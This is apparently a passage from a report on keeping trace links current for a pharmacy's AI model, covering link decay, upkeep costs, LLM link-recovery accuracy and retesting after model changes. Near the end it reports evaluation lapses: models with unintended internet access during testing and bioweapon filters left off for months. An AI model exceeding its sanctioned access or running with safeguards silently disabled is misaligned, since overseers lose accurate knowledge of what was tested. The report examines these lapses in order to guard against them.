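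The public data can't fully answer the question either. Rahimi and Cleland-Huang (2016), in *Artifact*, released the Cassandra code and feature descriptions for all 27 versions, but matrices for only the first and last. Comparing the two matrices would show how many links disappeared. If 30% had, then at a constant rate over the 26 steps between versions, about 1.4% of the remaining links would have been lost per release. But one big reorganisation of the code might have removed all of them at once, and a link added in version 8 that went stale by version 15 would not appear in either matrix.

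Mills, Escobar-Avila and Haiduc (2018), in *Automatic Traceability Maintenance via Machine Learning Classification*, trained a program on a project's existing links to judge whether any two artefacts should be linked. The program could then assess new pairs and reassess old ones after a change. On 11 standard datasets, it did better than seven methods based on comparing text. They too state that links can degrade quickly but do not measure how quickly.

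Both programs need good links to start with, and Rempel's results suggest many projects don't have them. The Trace Link Evolver would also need new rules before the pharmacy could use it, because its existing rules describe changes to code and the pharmacy mostly edits English sentences.

### What a small rate would do

In the absence of a measured rate, an invented one can at least show why the question matters. Suppose that 3% of the pharmacy's links go stale at each release and nobody repairs them. The share still current after *n* releases is 0.97<sup>*n*</sup>, so after 12 releases it is:

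0.97<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.69

About 31% of the links would be stale. With a new prompt every two weeks, the pharmacy would reach that point in under six months.

An auditor who wants to rely on R7 needs all four of its links: to the hazard, to clause 12, to T7 and from T7 to its result. If the links fail independently, the chance that all four are current is:

0.69<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.23

The next table repeats the calculation for a lower rate and a higher one.

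| Links going stale at each release | One link still current after 12 releases | All four still current after 12 releases | One link still current after 25 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 62% | 78% |
| 3% | 69% | 23% | 47% |
| 5% | 54% | 9% | 28% |

The four links would go stale at different rates, because the hazard changes rarely and the prompt changes often. This makes little difference to the combined figure as long as the average rate stays the same. If the link to clause 12 went stale at 8% per release, two others at 2% and the link to the hazard never, the chance that all four were current after 12 releases would still be about 23%. If the build automatically reran T7 and recorded the result correctly at every release, only the other three links could go stale, and at 3% each the chance would rise to 33%.

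The assumption that links fail independently is more doubtful. Three of the four links have R7 at one end, so rewriting R7 could make all three stale on the same day. If the four links always failed together, the figure would be 69% instead of 23%, because all four would be current whenever any one of them was. If half of the 3% came from changes that broke all four links and half from separate failures, the figure would be about 40%.

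Correlated changes therefore make it more likely that R7's links are all sound, but they also make the state of the whole matrix harder to predict. The pharmacy's matrix should have 60 links between requirements and test sets. If each had a 3% chance of going stale per release, an average of 18 would be stale after 12 releases, whether or not the failures were correlated. If the failures were independent, the number would usually fall between 11 and 26. If most came from an occasional rewrite of the whole prompt, there might be almost none for months and then 40 in an afternoon. An auditor who checked ten links just before the rewrite would get a reassuring result that soon no longer held. But people are more likely to notice a large rewrite than one link going stale every week or two.

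The calculation also assumes that nobody repairs stale links, which is too pessimistic for most projects. If people corrected a tenth of the links that were stale at each release, the share of current links would stop falling at about 79%, because repairs would balance new failures. If they corrected half, it would settle at about 97%. The rate of repair therefore matters as much as the rate of decay. The references that Tan and colleagues studied went uncorrected for years, which suggests that the rate of repair can be very low without a deliberate check.

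### The measurement that is missing

Researchers would need to follow individual requirement links from release to release to settle the matter. Tan and colleagues' method is a good model because it shows when a reference went out of date and how long it stayed that way. For each revision of a project, they record whether a document mentions a piece of code and how many times the name occurs in the code itself. In one project, a row of entries reads 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 and then a dash. The name occurred three times in the code, then disappeared while the document still mentioned it, and four revisions later somebody removed the mention.

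For requirement links, people would have to make the judgement that Tan and colleagues left to software. The researchers would start with a matrix that experts had checked in full. At every release, two reviewers would independently read the artefacts at both ends of each link and decide whether it still held. The reviewers would first need to agree on the link's purpose, since Niu, Wang and Gupta found that people's judgements vary with the task. The researchers could also add some links they knew to be stale, to see how many the reviewers caught. For each failed link, they would record which artefact had changed and whether other links had failed at the same release. They would also search each new version for unrecorded relations and report these missing links separately from stale ones.

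One small project would give only a rough estimate of how often links go stale. If researchers followed 60 links for 12 releases and saw 18 go stale, the rate would be about 3% per release, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7% to 4.6%. That interval assumes that links go stale independently. If a single rewrite had caused 15 of the 18, the estimate would mainly reflect that rewrite. Researchers would therefore need to study many projects, including AI systems whose prompts and models change every few weeks. In some of these projects, developers would have to leave stale links unrepaired so that researchers could measure how quickly links go stale without maintenance.

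## What trace links cost to keep and what they return

Leaving stale links unrepaired can also make sense outside a study, if repairing them would take more work than it saved. Few researchers have measured either the work required or the work saved. One controlled experiment measured how much correct links help the people who use them, but most of the evidence on the effort links require consists of a few old estimates and practitioners' opinions.

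### What people gain from correct links

In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, Mäder and Egyed (2015) asked 71 people to redo real maintenance tasks on two programs, one for scheduling projects and one for healthcare. Participants had trace links for only half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would reflect their understanding of the problem rather than their programming skill. With links, they were on average 24% faster and produced 50% more correct solutions.

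The second figure is relative, so if people without links solved 40 out of 100 tasks correctly, people with links would solve 60. If "24% faster" means 24% less time, a task that took an hour without links would take about 46 minutes with them.

Participants received ready-made links, so the experiment shows how links help people who did not have to create or correct them. It provides little evidence about stale links, which could lead people to work faster but make mistakes. Working on paper may have exaggerated the difference in correctness. A developer at a computer would run the program, notice some of the mistakes and fix them, so part of the benefit would be saved time instead of greater correctness.

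The pharmacy would probably save less time on its prompt than these participants saved on code, because an editor can read the whole prompt in a few minutes. Links to the tests could save more, because without them somebody looking for the questions that check R7 might have to search 25 test sets containing 7,500 questions.

Rempel and Mäder (2017) compared 24 open-source projects and found lower defect rates in those with more complete links, a result that Mäder also summarises in the proceedings edited by Antoniol and colleagues. The links may not have caused the difference. An experienced team may both record its links and review its code carefully, and the reviews alone could explain the lower defect rate. A team with few defects to fix also has more time to keep records. However, teams that keep good records may also report more of their defects, which would hide part of any real benefit.

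Even if complete links do prevent defects, the pharmacy can't use a comparison of whole projects to decide which of its links to keep. Mäder also co-wrote the paper on the experiment, so it would be useful for another group to repeat this work.

### What the work costs

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Traceability on Software Maintenance and Evolution*, reviewed 63 studies published between January 2000 and May 2020. They sort the costs of tracing into four types: creating and correcting links, understanding them, using them in maintenance work, and acquiring the necessary skills. The first type is the most common, mentioned in 22 of the 63 studies. The review does not quantify any of these costs.

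The studies are also weak evidence of benefit. Of the 63, 36 used a toy example or a demonstration as evidence. Ten were industrial studies, and only two described methods that companies had adopted. Sixty had no co-author from industry.

Heindl and Biffl provide some of the few figures on tracing effort. In their 2005 case study, value-based tracing, which reserves detailed links for the most important requirements, took about 35% of the effort of tracing everything in detail. Their later estimates for the Austrian bank imply that linking every test case in advance would take about 45 minutes per test case, and that leaving some detail until somebody needed it would reduce the total by 24%. Neither study gives the time needed to correct one link after a change, which is the figure the pharmacy most needs.

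*Factors Influencing Requirements Traceability Practice* (Ramesh, 1998) describes how organisations view the cost of tracing on defence and other large projects. It draws on 28 focus groups in 26 organisations, with project budgets from $15 million to several billion. Nine organisations traced mainly because a sponsor or a standard required it. They saw tracing as an "expensive overhead", tended to leave it until late in the project, and cut it early when money ran short. The other 17 considered its costs and benefits over the whole life of a system.

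Both groups may have been right about their own projects. The typical system had about 1,000 requirements in the first group and about 10,000 in the second, and it is easier to remember how 1,000 requirements fit together than how 10,000 do. The first group also got less from what it spent on tracing. It often produced matrices that nobody updated, and these soon became much less useful. It traced all requirements in the same way, whereas many organisations in the second group kept detailed links only for mission-critical requirements.

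The work of keeping trace links can also discourage changes. Rempel describes the "Big Freeze", in which reassessing and recertifying a product takes so much effort that developers avoid changing it. This could make a system less safe. If every edit to clause 12 required a week of paperwork, the pharmacy might postpone an edit that would prevent overdoses.

### Why people who value links still neglect them

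For *Why don't we trace?* (2023), Ruiz, Hu and Dalpiaz surveyed 55 software practitioners and interviewed 14, including eight who had taken the survey. Of those who answered each question, 80% agreed that cost was the main obstacle to better tracing, but only 37% thought the costs outweighed the benefits.

The interviews help to explain the difference. One product owner thought the benefits of tracing outweighed the costs, but said the company could not afford it. The same person also said that the people who benefit are usually not the people who pay. Another interviewee said clients who bought cheap software would never pay for tracing. A third found the benefits "minimal, or unknown" and the costs "much more apparent".

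Interviewees disagreed about whether time was the issue. A developer of educational games said that maintaining links took a lot of time. A requirements engineer thought that many people saw no benefit in links and that time was not the issue. In some small companies, people asked each other instead of consulting links.

The respondents gave opinions and were not required to measure hours or defects. Ruiz and colleagues sought people who had experience with tracing or views about it, so the survey probably underrepresents people who have never thought about tracing. Only 20 of the 55 respondents worked on safety-critical systems.

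Long before this survey, Ramesh's focus groups had noted that the person who records a link is often not the person who later uses it. Some participants might also fear for their jobs if they wrote down what only they knew. In the pharmacy, the prompt editor would do most of the upkeep, while the benefits would go to auditors, future editors and, above all, children whose parents use the assistant. An editor who skips the upkeep may therefore be responding sensibly to the incentives, even if the links are worth keeping.

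The delay before a trace link becomes useful makes the problem worse. Participants at the meeting that Antoniol and colleagues organised pointed out that a developer who links a code change to an issue gets an immediate reward because the issue closes, whereas the reward for linking a requirement to a test may come only at certification. Wohlrab, Knauss and colleagues (2018) add in *Collaborative traceability management* that links are hard to use and maintain because artefacts change constantly. The editor may therefore have to correct a link several times before anyone benefits from it.

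One answer is to record links as a by-product of work that people already do. *Tracing Requirements and Source Code During Software Development* (Delater and Paech, 2013) tested such a method with 12 students. A developer selects a task from the project's list, and software records which requirements the developer opens and which code files change during that task. At the end, the developer removes anything irrelevant, and the software links the rest. With this method, an editor who opened R7 before changing clause 12 would need only a few seconds to confirm the link.

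Delater and Paech measured how accurate the links were and asked the students whether the tool was easy to use. Those results suggest that people could adopt the method, but they don't show how much time it saves.

### A break-even rule

Without good measurements, the pharmacy can still work out what would have to be true for a link to be worth keeping. Let *u* be the minutes of upkeep a link needs at each release, *p* the chance that somebody uses the link during that release, and *s* the minutes that each use saves. On time alone, the link pays if:

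*p* × *s* > *u*

Suppose a link takes 5 minutes to keep correct at each release and has a 2% chance of being used. People then use it about once in 50 releases, so the pharmacy spends about 5/0.02 = 250 minutes on upkeep for every use. Each use must save more than that, or just over four hours, to make up for the upkeep.

The table gives the saving per use at which a link breaks even.

| Upkeep per release | Used in 2% of releases | Used in 20% of releases | Used in every release |
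|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| 5 minutes | 250 minutes | 25 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 750 minutes | 75 minutes | 15 minutes |

R7's links belong in the last column, because a reviewer needs them at every release. Detailed links from R31, the tone requirement, to every clause that affects it probably belong in the first column. The whole prompt is two pages long, so knowing in advance which clauses make the assistant sound warm is unlikely to save four hours.

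How much time a link saves depends on what people would do without it. If somebody could find T7 in 20 minutes by searching the test sets, the link saves at most 20 minutes per use. If upkeep takes 5 minutes per release, the link saves time overall only if people use it in more than a quarter of releases. The benefit is harder to express in minutes when a search would fail, as it did at the telecommunications company in *When Traceability Goes Awry*, which was left without an answer to its question.

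The rule also treats each link separately, although a maintenance task usually draws on several. Mäder and Egyed's results are easier to apply to the whole matrix. At 5 minutes each, the pharmacy's 60 links between requirements and test sets need 300 minutes of upkeep per release. If links save 14 minutes on an hour-long task, the pharmacy would have to do about 21 such tasks per release to recover that time. A small team that releases every two weeks is unlikely to do that many.

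Links could save more time by preventing mistakes than by speeding up work. Suppose they raise the share of correct solutions from 40% to 60%, and each wrong solution takes four hours to fix. Links then save another 48 minutes per task on average (20% of 240 minutes), for a total of about 62 minutes. The pharmacy would break even at five tasks per release instead of 21. The 40% and the four hours are invented, and the calculation assumes the links are as accurate as those in the experiment. Still, a study that measures only speed could miss most of the benefit.

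Easy reruns reduce the time the pharmacy loses to mistakes. If an automated run of T7 catches a bad edit within minutes, four hours is far too high an estimate of that loss. It may be too low for a mistake that T7 can't detect, which the pharmacy might discover only from a complaint.

### Rare disasters and legal duties

A calculation of staff time leaves out the harm of a child's overdose. To include it, the pharmacy would have to add the value of any reduction in the chance of serious harm. Suppose an hour of staff time costs $60, so that 5 minutes of upkeep cost $5, and the pharmacy values avoiding one fatal overdose at $10 million. Upkeep would then be worthwhile even if the link never saved any time, provided that it lowered the chance of a fatal overdose by more than one in two million per release.

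Nobody could measure so small a reduction. The pharmacy would need about six million link-releases (one link over one release) without a death even to show, by the rule of three, that neglected links lead to a death less than once in two million. Its 60 links produce 1,500 link-releases a year, so this would take 4,000 years. Whether upkeep is worth its cost therefore depends on a guess about how much it lowers the risk. Upkeep that costs $5 is worth $10 if it lowers the risk by one in a million, but only 10 cents if it lowers the risk by one in 100 million.

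If the possible disaster is large enough, this reasoning could justify any amount of upkeep for any link. The pharmacy should therefore also ask what else it could do with the 125 hours a year that keeping all 60 links correct would take. A pharmacist who spent some of those hours writing harder questions for T7 might prevent more overdoses than an editor who spent them checking the link between opening hours and the prompt. The case for upkeep is much stronger for the links that connect R7 to its hazard, clause and test, because an error there could directly hide a dangerous change. But even those links protect people only if someone acts on what they reveal, as the 737 MAX showed.

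A legal or contractual duty to keep a link simplifies the decision. If an authority would refuse approval because a required link was missing, the pharmacy would need to keep that link even if developers rarely used it. It would only have to decide how to keep the link correct with the least work.

Ruiz and colleagues found that, of the 47 survey respondents who traced at least sometimes, 49% did so because of a mandate and 57% because they expected benefits. Customer requests were a reason for 47% of those working on safety-critical systems, but only 17% of the others.

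A duty to produce trace links does not ensure that anybody maintains them. In Ramesh's study, organisations that traced mainly to satisfy a mandate often left their matrices out of date. An authority that looks at the matrix only once, before approval, gives a developer little reason to correct it afterwards. If the authority instead picked a few requirements each year and asked to see their current evidence, the developer would have more reason to keep the links up to date.

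### How AI agents could change the sum

The figures for effort and benefit all predate today's AI agents, so we can't tell from them whether agents have reduced the work of upkeep. An agent could plausibly read every edit to the pharmacy's prompt, compare it with the linked requirements and propose corrections. The pharmacy would still have to count the time people spend checking those proposals, which could offset much of the time saved.

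If agents reduce the time it takes to maintain trace links, more links might not be worth keeping, because agents could also make it quicker to find a link on demand. Suppose that without an agent, upkeep takes 5 minutes per release and finding the link from scratch takes an hour. Keeping the link saves time if people use it in more than about 8% of releases. If an agent cuts upkeep to 1 minute and the search to 5 minutes, the threshold rises to 20%, so fewer links are worth keeping. This would not apply to records of what a reviewer relied on, which nobody can reconstruct reliably afterwards.

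Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning teams that maintain similar AI systems to three ways of working. Some teams would correct their links by hand, some would approve corrections that an agent proposed, and some would store no links and ask an agent to find them when needed. After six months of ordinary releases, every team would receive the same change requests and audit questions.

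The researchers would record the time people spent on upkeep, checking the agent's work and the final tasks, along with the cost of running the agent. They would also count correct solutions. Some tasks would be ones where overlooking a link would lead to a dangerous change, since real disasters are too rare to observe. Unlike Mäder and Egyed's participants, these teams would use links that were six months old.

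Such a study would need roughly 100 independent tasks for each way of working to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct solutions from 40% to 60%. Ten teams doing ten tasks each would not be enough, because tasks done by the same team are not fully independent.

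## How accurate automated recovery is, and whether human checking corrects it

Asking an agent to find links when somebody needs them saves work only if the agent finds the right ones. Recent tools find between about 40% and more than 90% of the true links, and the tools that find the most usually also propose many wrong ones. Somebody then has to remove the wrong links, and experiments suggest that people who try also remove some correct ones.

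### From matching words to judging meaning

Researchers began to treat tracing as a search problem in the early 2000s. Their first tools turned each text into a list of word counts, gave rare words more weight, and scored each pair of texts by how closely their lists matched. *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) describes later tools that also accounted for words that tend to occur together, or learned from links people had already confirmed. Others used BERT, an earlier and much smaller kind of language model, after training it further on known links. A large language model can work without this further training. Given two texts and a question, such as whether a test checks a requirement, it answers yes or no.

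Alturayeif and colleagues compared word matching with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on four public datasets. The model's prompt included two examples from the same project, one linked pair and one unlinked pair.

| Links between | True links among all pairs | Word matching: precision, recall | GPT-4o-mini: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA requirements and design descriptions | 4% | 32%, 61% | 40%, 82% |
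| Use cases and test cases for a clinic's software | 3% | 49%, 72% | 58%, 93% |
| Use cases and interaction diagrams for the same software | 4% | 44%, 70% | 89%, 80% |
| Healthcare software requirements and US health regulations | 1% | 12%, 39% | 41%, 84% |

The language model did better on both measures in every row. The rows for test cases and regulations are closest to the pharmacy's task of linking R7 to T7 and to the clauses of a policy. But the tests are small. Alturayeif and colleagues kept 40% of the pairs for the final test, which leaves only about ten true links in the diagram task, so finding or missing one link would change recall there by about ten percentage points.

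Small changes to the prompt also affect accuracy. On a separate part of the NASA data, asking whether a design element "directly" fulfils a requirement, instead of whether it fulfils it, raised precision from 38% to 49% and left recall unchanged. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, found only 6% of the true links with a prompt that also contained the word "directly". The pharmacy would have to measure accuracy again if it changed its tracing prompt or model.

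### Reading the whole codebase at once

*Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, which Banerjee and colleagues published in November 2026, tests whether tools still need to retrieve a few likely files before a language model judges them. Every method in the main comparison used the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on three Java projects: eTour (tourism), iTrust (healthcare) and Dronology (drones).

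The baseline, a new version of the tool LiSSA, retrieves 20 files for each requirement. The model receives only those files, which caps recall at an average of 59.5% over the three projects. The last two columns of the table show GPT-5's results when it read all the files and had instructions to favour recall.

| Project | Possible pairs | True links | Ceiling on recall with retrieval | Recall, whole codebase | Precision, whole codebase |
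|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTour | 6,728 | 308 | 80.5% | 87.3% | 23.6% |
| iTrust | 29,606 | 286 | 53.1% | 85.7% | 11.6% |
| Dronology | 10,488 | 393 | 44.8% | 69.7% | 18.3% |

Dronology's ceiling is low partly because a few of its requirements are very broad. One requires each waypoint to have a longitude, a latitude and an altitude, and the answer set links it to 76 files. A tool that retrieves 20 files must miss at least 56 of those links, which is 14% of all the true links in the project. Retrieving more files would raise the ceiling but also give the model more files to judge.

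Banerjee and colleagues tried two prompts with retrieval, with the whole codebase, and with the debate between copies of the model. In the cautious prompt, they asked which files have a trace link to the requirement. In the recall-seeking prompt, they also told the model to prefer false positives to false negatives. The averages are below.

| Method | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
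| Retrieval | Cautious | 43.6% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Retrieval | Recall-seeking | 30.2% | 55.1% | 46.6% |
| Whole codebase | Cautious | 43.5% | 50.4% | 46.8% |
| Whole codebase | Recall-seeking | 17.8% | 80.9% | 46.3% |
| Debate | Cautious | 35.8% | 60.2% | 50.8% |
| Debate | Recall-seeking | 24.5% | 71.0% | 49.5% |

When both methods use the recall-seeking prompt, reading the whole codebase raises recall by 25.8 percentage points over the retrieval tool. The headline gain of 38.6 points comes from a comparison that gives the retrieval tool a cautious prompt instead. Reading everything lets the model find links that retrieval would have excluded, but the model also proposes so many wrong links that the F2 scores are almost equal when the prompts match.

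Debate scores a few points higher. In iTrust, for example, one use case displays a lab procedure along with the patient's and technician's names. The lab record stores only ID numbers, so the program gets the names through an authentication file that never mentions lab procedures. With the cautious prompt, a single model found one of the six files that the answer set links to this use case, while debate found three, including the authentication file. With the recall-seeking prompt, debate found a fourth but proposed 16 files instead of eight.

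### Why scores differ between tasks

Other studies report far higher precision. *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (Alor, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025) tested how well three language models could link passages of documentation to code in two open-source projects. Precision ranged from 87% to 100% and recall from 47% to 75%. The best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 95% precision and 68% recall on Crawl4AI, a program that collects web pages.

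Precision was higher in Crawl4AI mainly because more of its pairs were true links. About 20% of them are, partly because Alor and colleagues left out passages that had no links, compared with between 1% and 5% in the three Java projects. Claude wrongly linked about 1% of the unrelated pairs in Crawl4AI. GPT-5, reading whole codebases with the cautious prompt, was not much worse, wrongly linking between 1.2% and 2.3%, but its precision averaged only 43.5%.

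Suppose a tool finds 70% of the true links and wrongly links 1% of the unrelated pairs. Its precision depends heavily on how many of 10,000 pairs are true:

| True links | Right links proposed | Wrong links proposed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,400 | 80 | 95% |
| 200 | 140 | 98 | 59% |
| 100 | 70 | 99 | 41% |

The same effect explains why iTrust has the lowest precision of the three Java projects, even though GPT-5 made proportionally fewer false links there. With the recall-seeking prompt, it wrongly linked 6% of iTrust's unrelated pairs, compared with 14% in eTour and 12% in Dronology. But only about 1% of iTrust's pairs are true links, compared with 4.6% in eTour and 3.7% in Dronology. Before relying on a published precision figure, the pharmacy should check that the share of true links in the tested data was close to its own 6%.

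Recall depends more on how explicitly one text refers to the other. In Crawl4AI, the documentation named the code in 45% of the links that Claude found and 9% of those it missed. Recall is also lower for broad requirements, like the one about waypoints, because most of the files they affect never mention them.

Models that score well on single links can also make mistakes in chains of links. Alor and colleagues asked the models to give the steps between a passage of documentation and the code it finally led to. The models got the end of the chain wrong less than 2% of the time, but they got the intermediate steps exactly right in only 13% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and project. That would be a serious weakness in a safety case, where every step from hazard to result has to hold. Another language model judged the models' explanations of correct links to be at least partly right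 more than 97% of the time, but fully right only 43% to 71% of the time.

Some studies can't measure recall. In *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering*, Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on records from the Rust programming language. They took nine development goals, each with a page tracking the work, and asked the models for the five most relevant passages in the developers' chat. Between 53% and 91% of the proposed links were correct, depending on the model, the prompt and whether the search started from the goal or the tracking page.

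Dąbrowski and colleagues did not report recall because nobody had a complete list of the true links among the chat's 80,642 messages. If 100 passages were relevant to a goal, five correct proposals would cover only 5% of them. The models also searched only the discussion already associated with each goal, which made the task easier. The result is encouraging for a developer who wants a few good places to start reading, but an auditor can't use it to determine what the models missed.

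### Whether the models had seen the answers

The datasets in TraceLLM and the three Java projects are public benchmarks that researchers have used repeatedly, so the models may have been trained on the files and even the answer sets. Banerjee and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. GPT-5 probably had not memorised the answers, because it proposed more than four wrong links for every right one. But if it was trained on the code, it may have interpreted that code more easily than it would a company's private code.

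Familiarity with the benchmarks would probably distort the comparison between methods less than it would distort their scores, since all the methods used the same model. Alor and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing projects created after 1 May 2024, when their models' training data had already ended. Those models still did well, so good tracing results do not depend entirely on memory. Their task was too different from the others to show how much familiarity might have raised the benchmark scores. Running one tool on both an old benchmark and a similar private project would give a better estimate.

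### What the rates mean in hours

Suppose a project has 10,000 possible pairs, of which 200 are true links. The average rates from the Java projects would give these results.

| Method | Links proposed | Right | Wrong | True links missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, cautious prompt | 194 | 85 | 109 | 115 |
| Retrieval, recall-seeking prompt | 365 | 110 | 255 | 90 |
| Debate, recall-seeking prompt | 580 | 142 | 438 | 58 |
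| Whole codebase, recall-seeking prompt | 909 | 162 | 747 | 38 |

If a reviewer needs a minute for each pair, checking all 10,000 would take about 167 hours, compared with 15 hours for the 909 proposals and just under ten for the debate's 580. The list of 909 contains 20 more true links than the list of 580, and finding each of them takes about 16 minutes of extra reading. That is a reasonable use of time if a missed link could hide a dangerous change.

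The last 38 links would be much harder to find because they would be scattered among the 9,091 pairs that the tool had not proposed. The reviewer would have to read for about four hours to find each one. Nobody is likely to do this, so the links would stay missing.

The minute per pair is a guess. A reviewer can dismiss an obviously unrelated file in seconds, but might need ten minutes to see why a file about authentication matters to a lab procedure. The stronger models released since these tests may also produce better lists.

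### Whether people correct the list

The table assumes that the reviewer recognises every right and wrong link. *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing* (Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues) tested how well people do this with 84 students at two American universities. Each student received a matrix of candidate links whose precision and recall the researchers chose in advance. The students had about an hour to remove wrong links and add missing ones; 46 used tracing software and 38 worked on paper. The project was a small program for formatting Java code, with 32 requirements, 17 tests and 23 true links among the 544 possible pairs.

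In the researchers' earlier, smaller studies, students who started with the best matrices almost always made them worse, while those who started with the worst improved them greatly. Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar's *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?* reports that, in the larger group, the quality of the starting matrix significantly affected the final precision and how much the students changed the matrix's accuracy, but had no significant effect on the final recall or F2 score. A better tool may therefore improve the finished matrix less than its own scores suggest.

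Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because nobody can improve a perfect matrix. The pattern could also arise even if reviewers were just as careful with good matrices as with bad ones. Suppose a reviewer judges nine out of ten candidate links correctly. Given 22 right links and one wrong one, the reviewer will on average remove two right links and probably the wrong one, which does more harm than good. Given 20 right links and 80 wrong ones, the same reviewer will on average remove two right links but also 72 wrong ones.

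This reviewer would improve the list of 909 proposed links but would not make it reliable. The reviewer would approve about 146 of the 162 correct links and 75 of the 747 wrong ones, so about a third of the links in the finished matrix would be wrong.

The experiment may not predict how well the pharmacy's staff would do. Many of the students had little experience of tracing, and they earned the same extra credit however well they did. They worked on one small program written by students, and the researchers prepared the answer set. A pharmacist who knew why R7 existed might make fewer mistakes. But the pharmacist might also have to review hundreds of candidates after a day's work, each with a persuasive explanation attached, and the experiment tested neither condition.

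An analysis of students' activity logs suggested that students tended to decide wrongly when they took unusually long over a link, and that when they reversed a decision, the new one tended to be wrong. There was too little data for statistical significance. Hesitating and reversing decisions may also not have caused the mistakes, because people hesitate most over the hardest links and would probably get many of those wrong however quickly they decided.

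Chitre and colleagues tried showing a warning whenever somebody hesitated or reversed a decision. In a pilot with 14 students, the nine who saw warnings finished with an average recall of 96%, compared with 78% for the other five. Precision was 16% and 8% respectively. However, the recall figures aren't quite consistent with the number of links added. All 14 students started from the same matrix, and the group without warnings added slightly more true links on average, so it should have had the higher recall. More students in that group had also failed to finish. The pilot is too small and its results too inconsistent to justify hurrying reviewers.

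### What accuracy would be enough

In triage, a person uses the list to decide what to read first. A wrong link wastes a minute or so, and a missed one does little harm if some other check would catch the problem. At the rates that Alturayeif and colleagues measured for use cases and test cases, a tool would propose about 78 links between the pharmacy's 40 requirements and 25 test sets. These would include 56 of the 60 true links and about 22 wrong ones. That is accurate enough for choosing which tests to read after a change to R7, because the build will rerun all 25 anyway, but not for choosing which tests to skip.

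An auditor needs much greater accuracy. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether every requirement has a test, and one requirement has none. Its row in the matrix should be empty, but a single wrong link would make it look tested. At the same rates, the tool wrongly links about 2.3% of unrelated pairs. The chance of at least one wrong link among the row's 25 cells is then:

1 − 0.977<sup>25</sup> ≈ 0.44

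A tool that wrongly linked 12% of unrelated pairs, as the recall-seeking method did on Dronology, would hide the gap 96% of the time. Keeping that chance below 5% would require no more than about one wrong link per 500 unrelated pairs. To reach that rate, a reviewer would have to reject 91% of the first tool's wrong links and more than 98% of the second's.

An auditor may also ask for everything that a change to one requirement affects. If the requirement has four links and the tool has an 81% chance of finding each, it will find all four only 43% of the time. A 95% chance of finding all four would require recall of nearly 99%. None of the tools described here meets both standards. Even a tool that did would show only which artefacts are related, not which ones a reviewer relied on at an earlier approval.

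These studies trace requirements, use cases and documentation to designs, tests, code, regulations and chat messages. None of them tests links from a safety requirement to the clauses of a system prompt, to a developer's policy on how its model should behave, or to an evaluation of hundreds of questions. Results for ordinary test cases may not carry over to such an evaluation. A test case usually describes what it checks, but someone may have to read many of T7's questions to see that every parent leaves out the weight.

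A test on such artefacts could use a better answer set than experts' opinions alone. If the pharmacy's prompt had 30 clauses, researchers could remove one clause at a time and rerun all 25 test sets, which would take 225,000 automated conversations. If removing a clause changed a test set's result, that would demonstrate a link between the two. Experts would still have to judge clauses that duplicate each other, since removing only one might change nothing, and whether each test set could expose a breach of its requirement.

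The researchers should include decoys such as T11, the test set that could not expose a breach of R7. They would then measure how many true links the tool found and how many unrelated pairs it linked, before and after people reviewed the list. Repeating the measurements after the next few prompt revisions would show whether the tool's accuracy lasted.

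## What a change of model, prompt or policy does to existing evidence

Every time the pharmacy revises its assistant, someone has to decide how far the existing evidence still applies. T7's 300 passes came from configuration C1, and customers may now be using a different one. The pharmacy might have changed the model, edited the prompt or reworded the policy behind R7. Each of these changes affects R7's four links differently.

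| Link | New model | Edited prompt | Reworded policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard to R7 | Usually holds | Holds | Needs rereading |
| R7 to clause 12 | Holds, but the model may follow the clause less reliably | Needs rereading if the edit affects clause 12 | Needs rereading |
| R7 to T7 | Holds unless the model brings new abilities | Usually holds | Needs rereading |
| T7 to its result | Describes only the old configuration | Describes only the old configuration | Still describes the current configuration, but may answer the wrong question |

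### A new model

A test result applies to a whole configuration, and the model is only one part of it. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The pharmacy should therefore be wary of a safety score that its supplier publishes for a model, because the supplier probably did not use the pharmacy's prompt, tools and filters.

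Careful reviewers state which models their conclusions cover. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses part of a risk report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, an independent evaluator, limits its conclusions to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and says they do not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. It also wrote one review of the report as it stood on 27 April 2026 and another that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anyone citing METR's view therefore needs to name both the model and the version of the report.

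The pharmacy can't assume that a newer model will do at least as well as the old one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) gives scores from a test of how far Anthropic's models could replace its researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased model scored 62.8%. The scores fell and then rose within a single family of models, and how reliably a model asks for a child's weight can change in the same way.

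Sometimes the configuration on record is not the one that ran. Mowshowitz also mentions an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, which the company discovered only in a later review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a mismatch during use that lasted eleven months. Tests with the filters on would have been poor evidence about those conversations. The pharmacy's build should therefore record the settings from the running system rather than from a plan.

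### What retesting costs

If a new model makes every old result doubtful, the simplest response is to run all the tests again. By the rule of three, 3,000 runs without a failure put R7's failure rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Doing the same for every requirement, over five model versions, would take:

3,000 runs × 40 requirements × 5 versions = 600,000 runs

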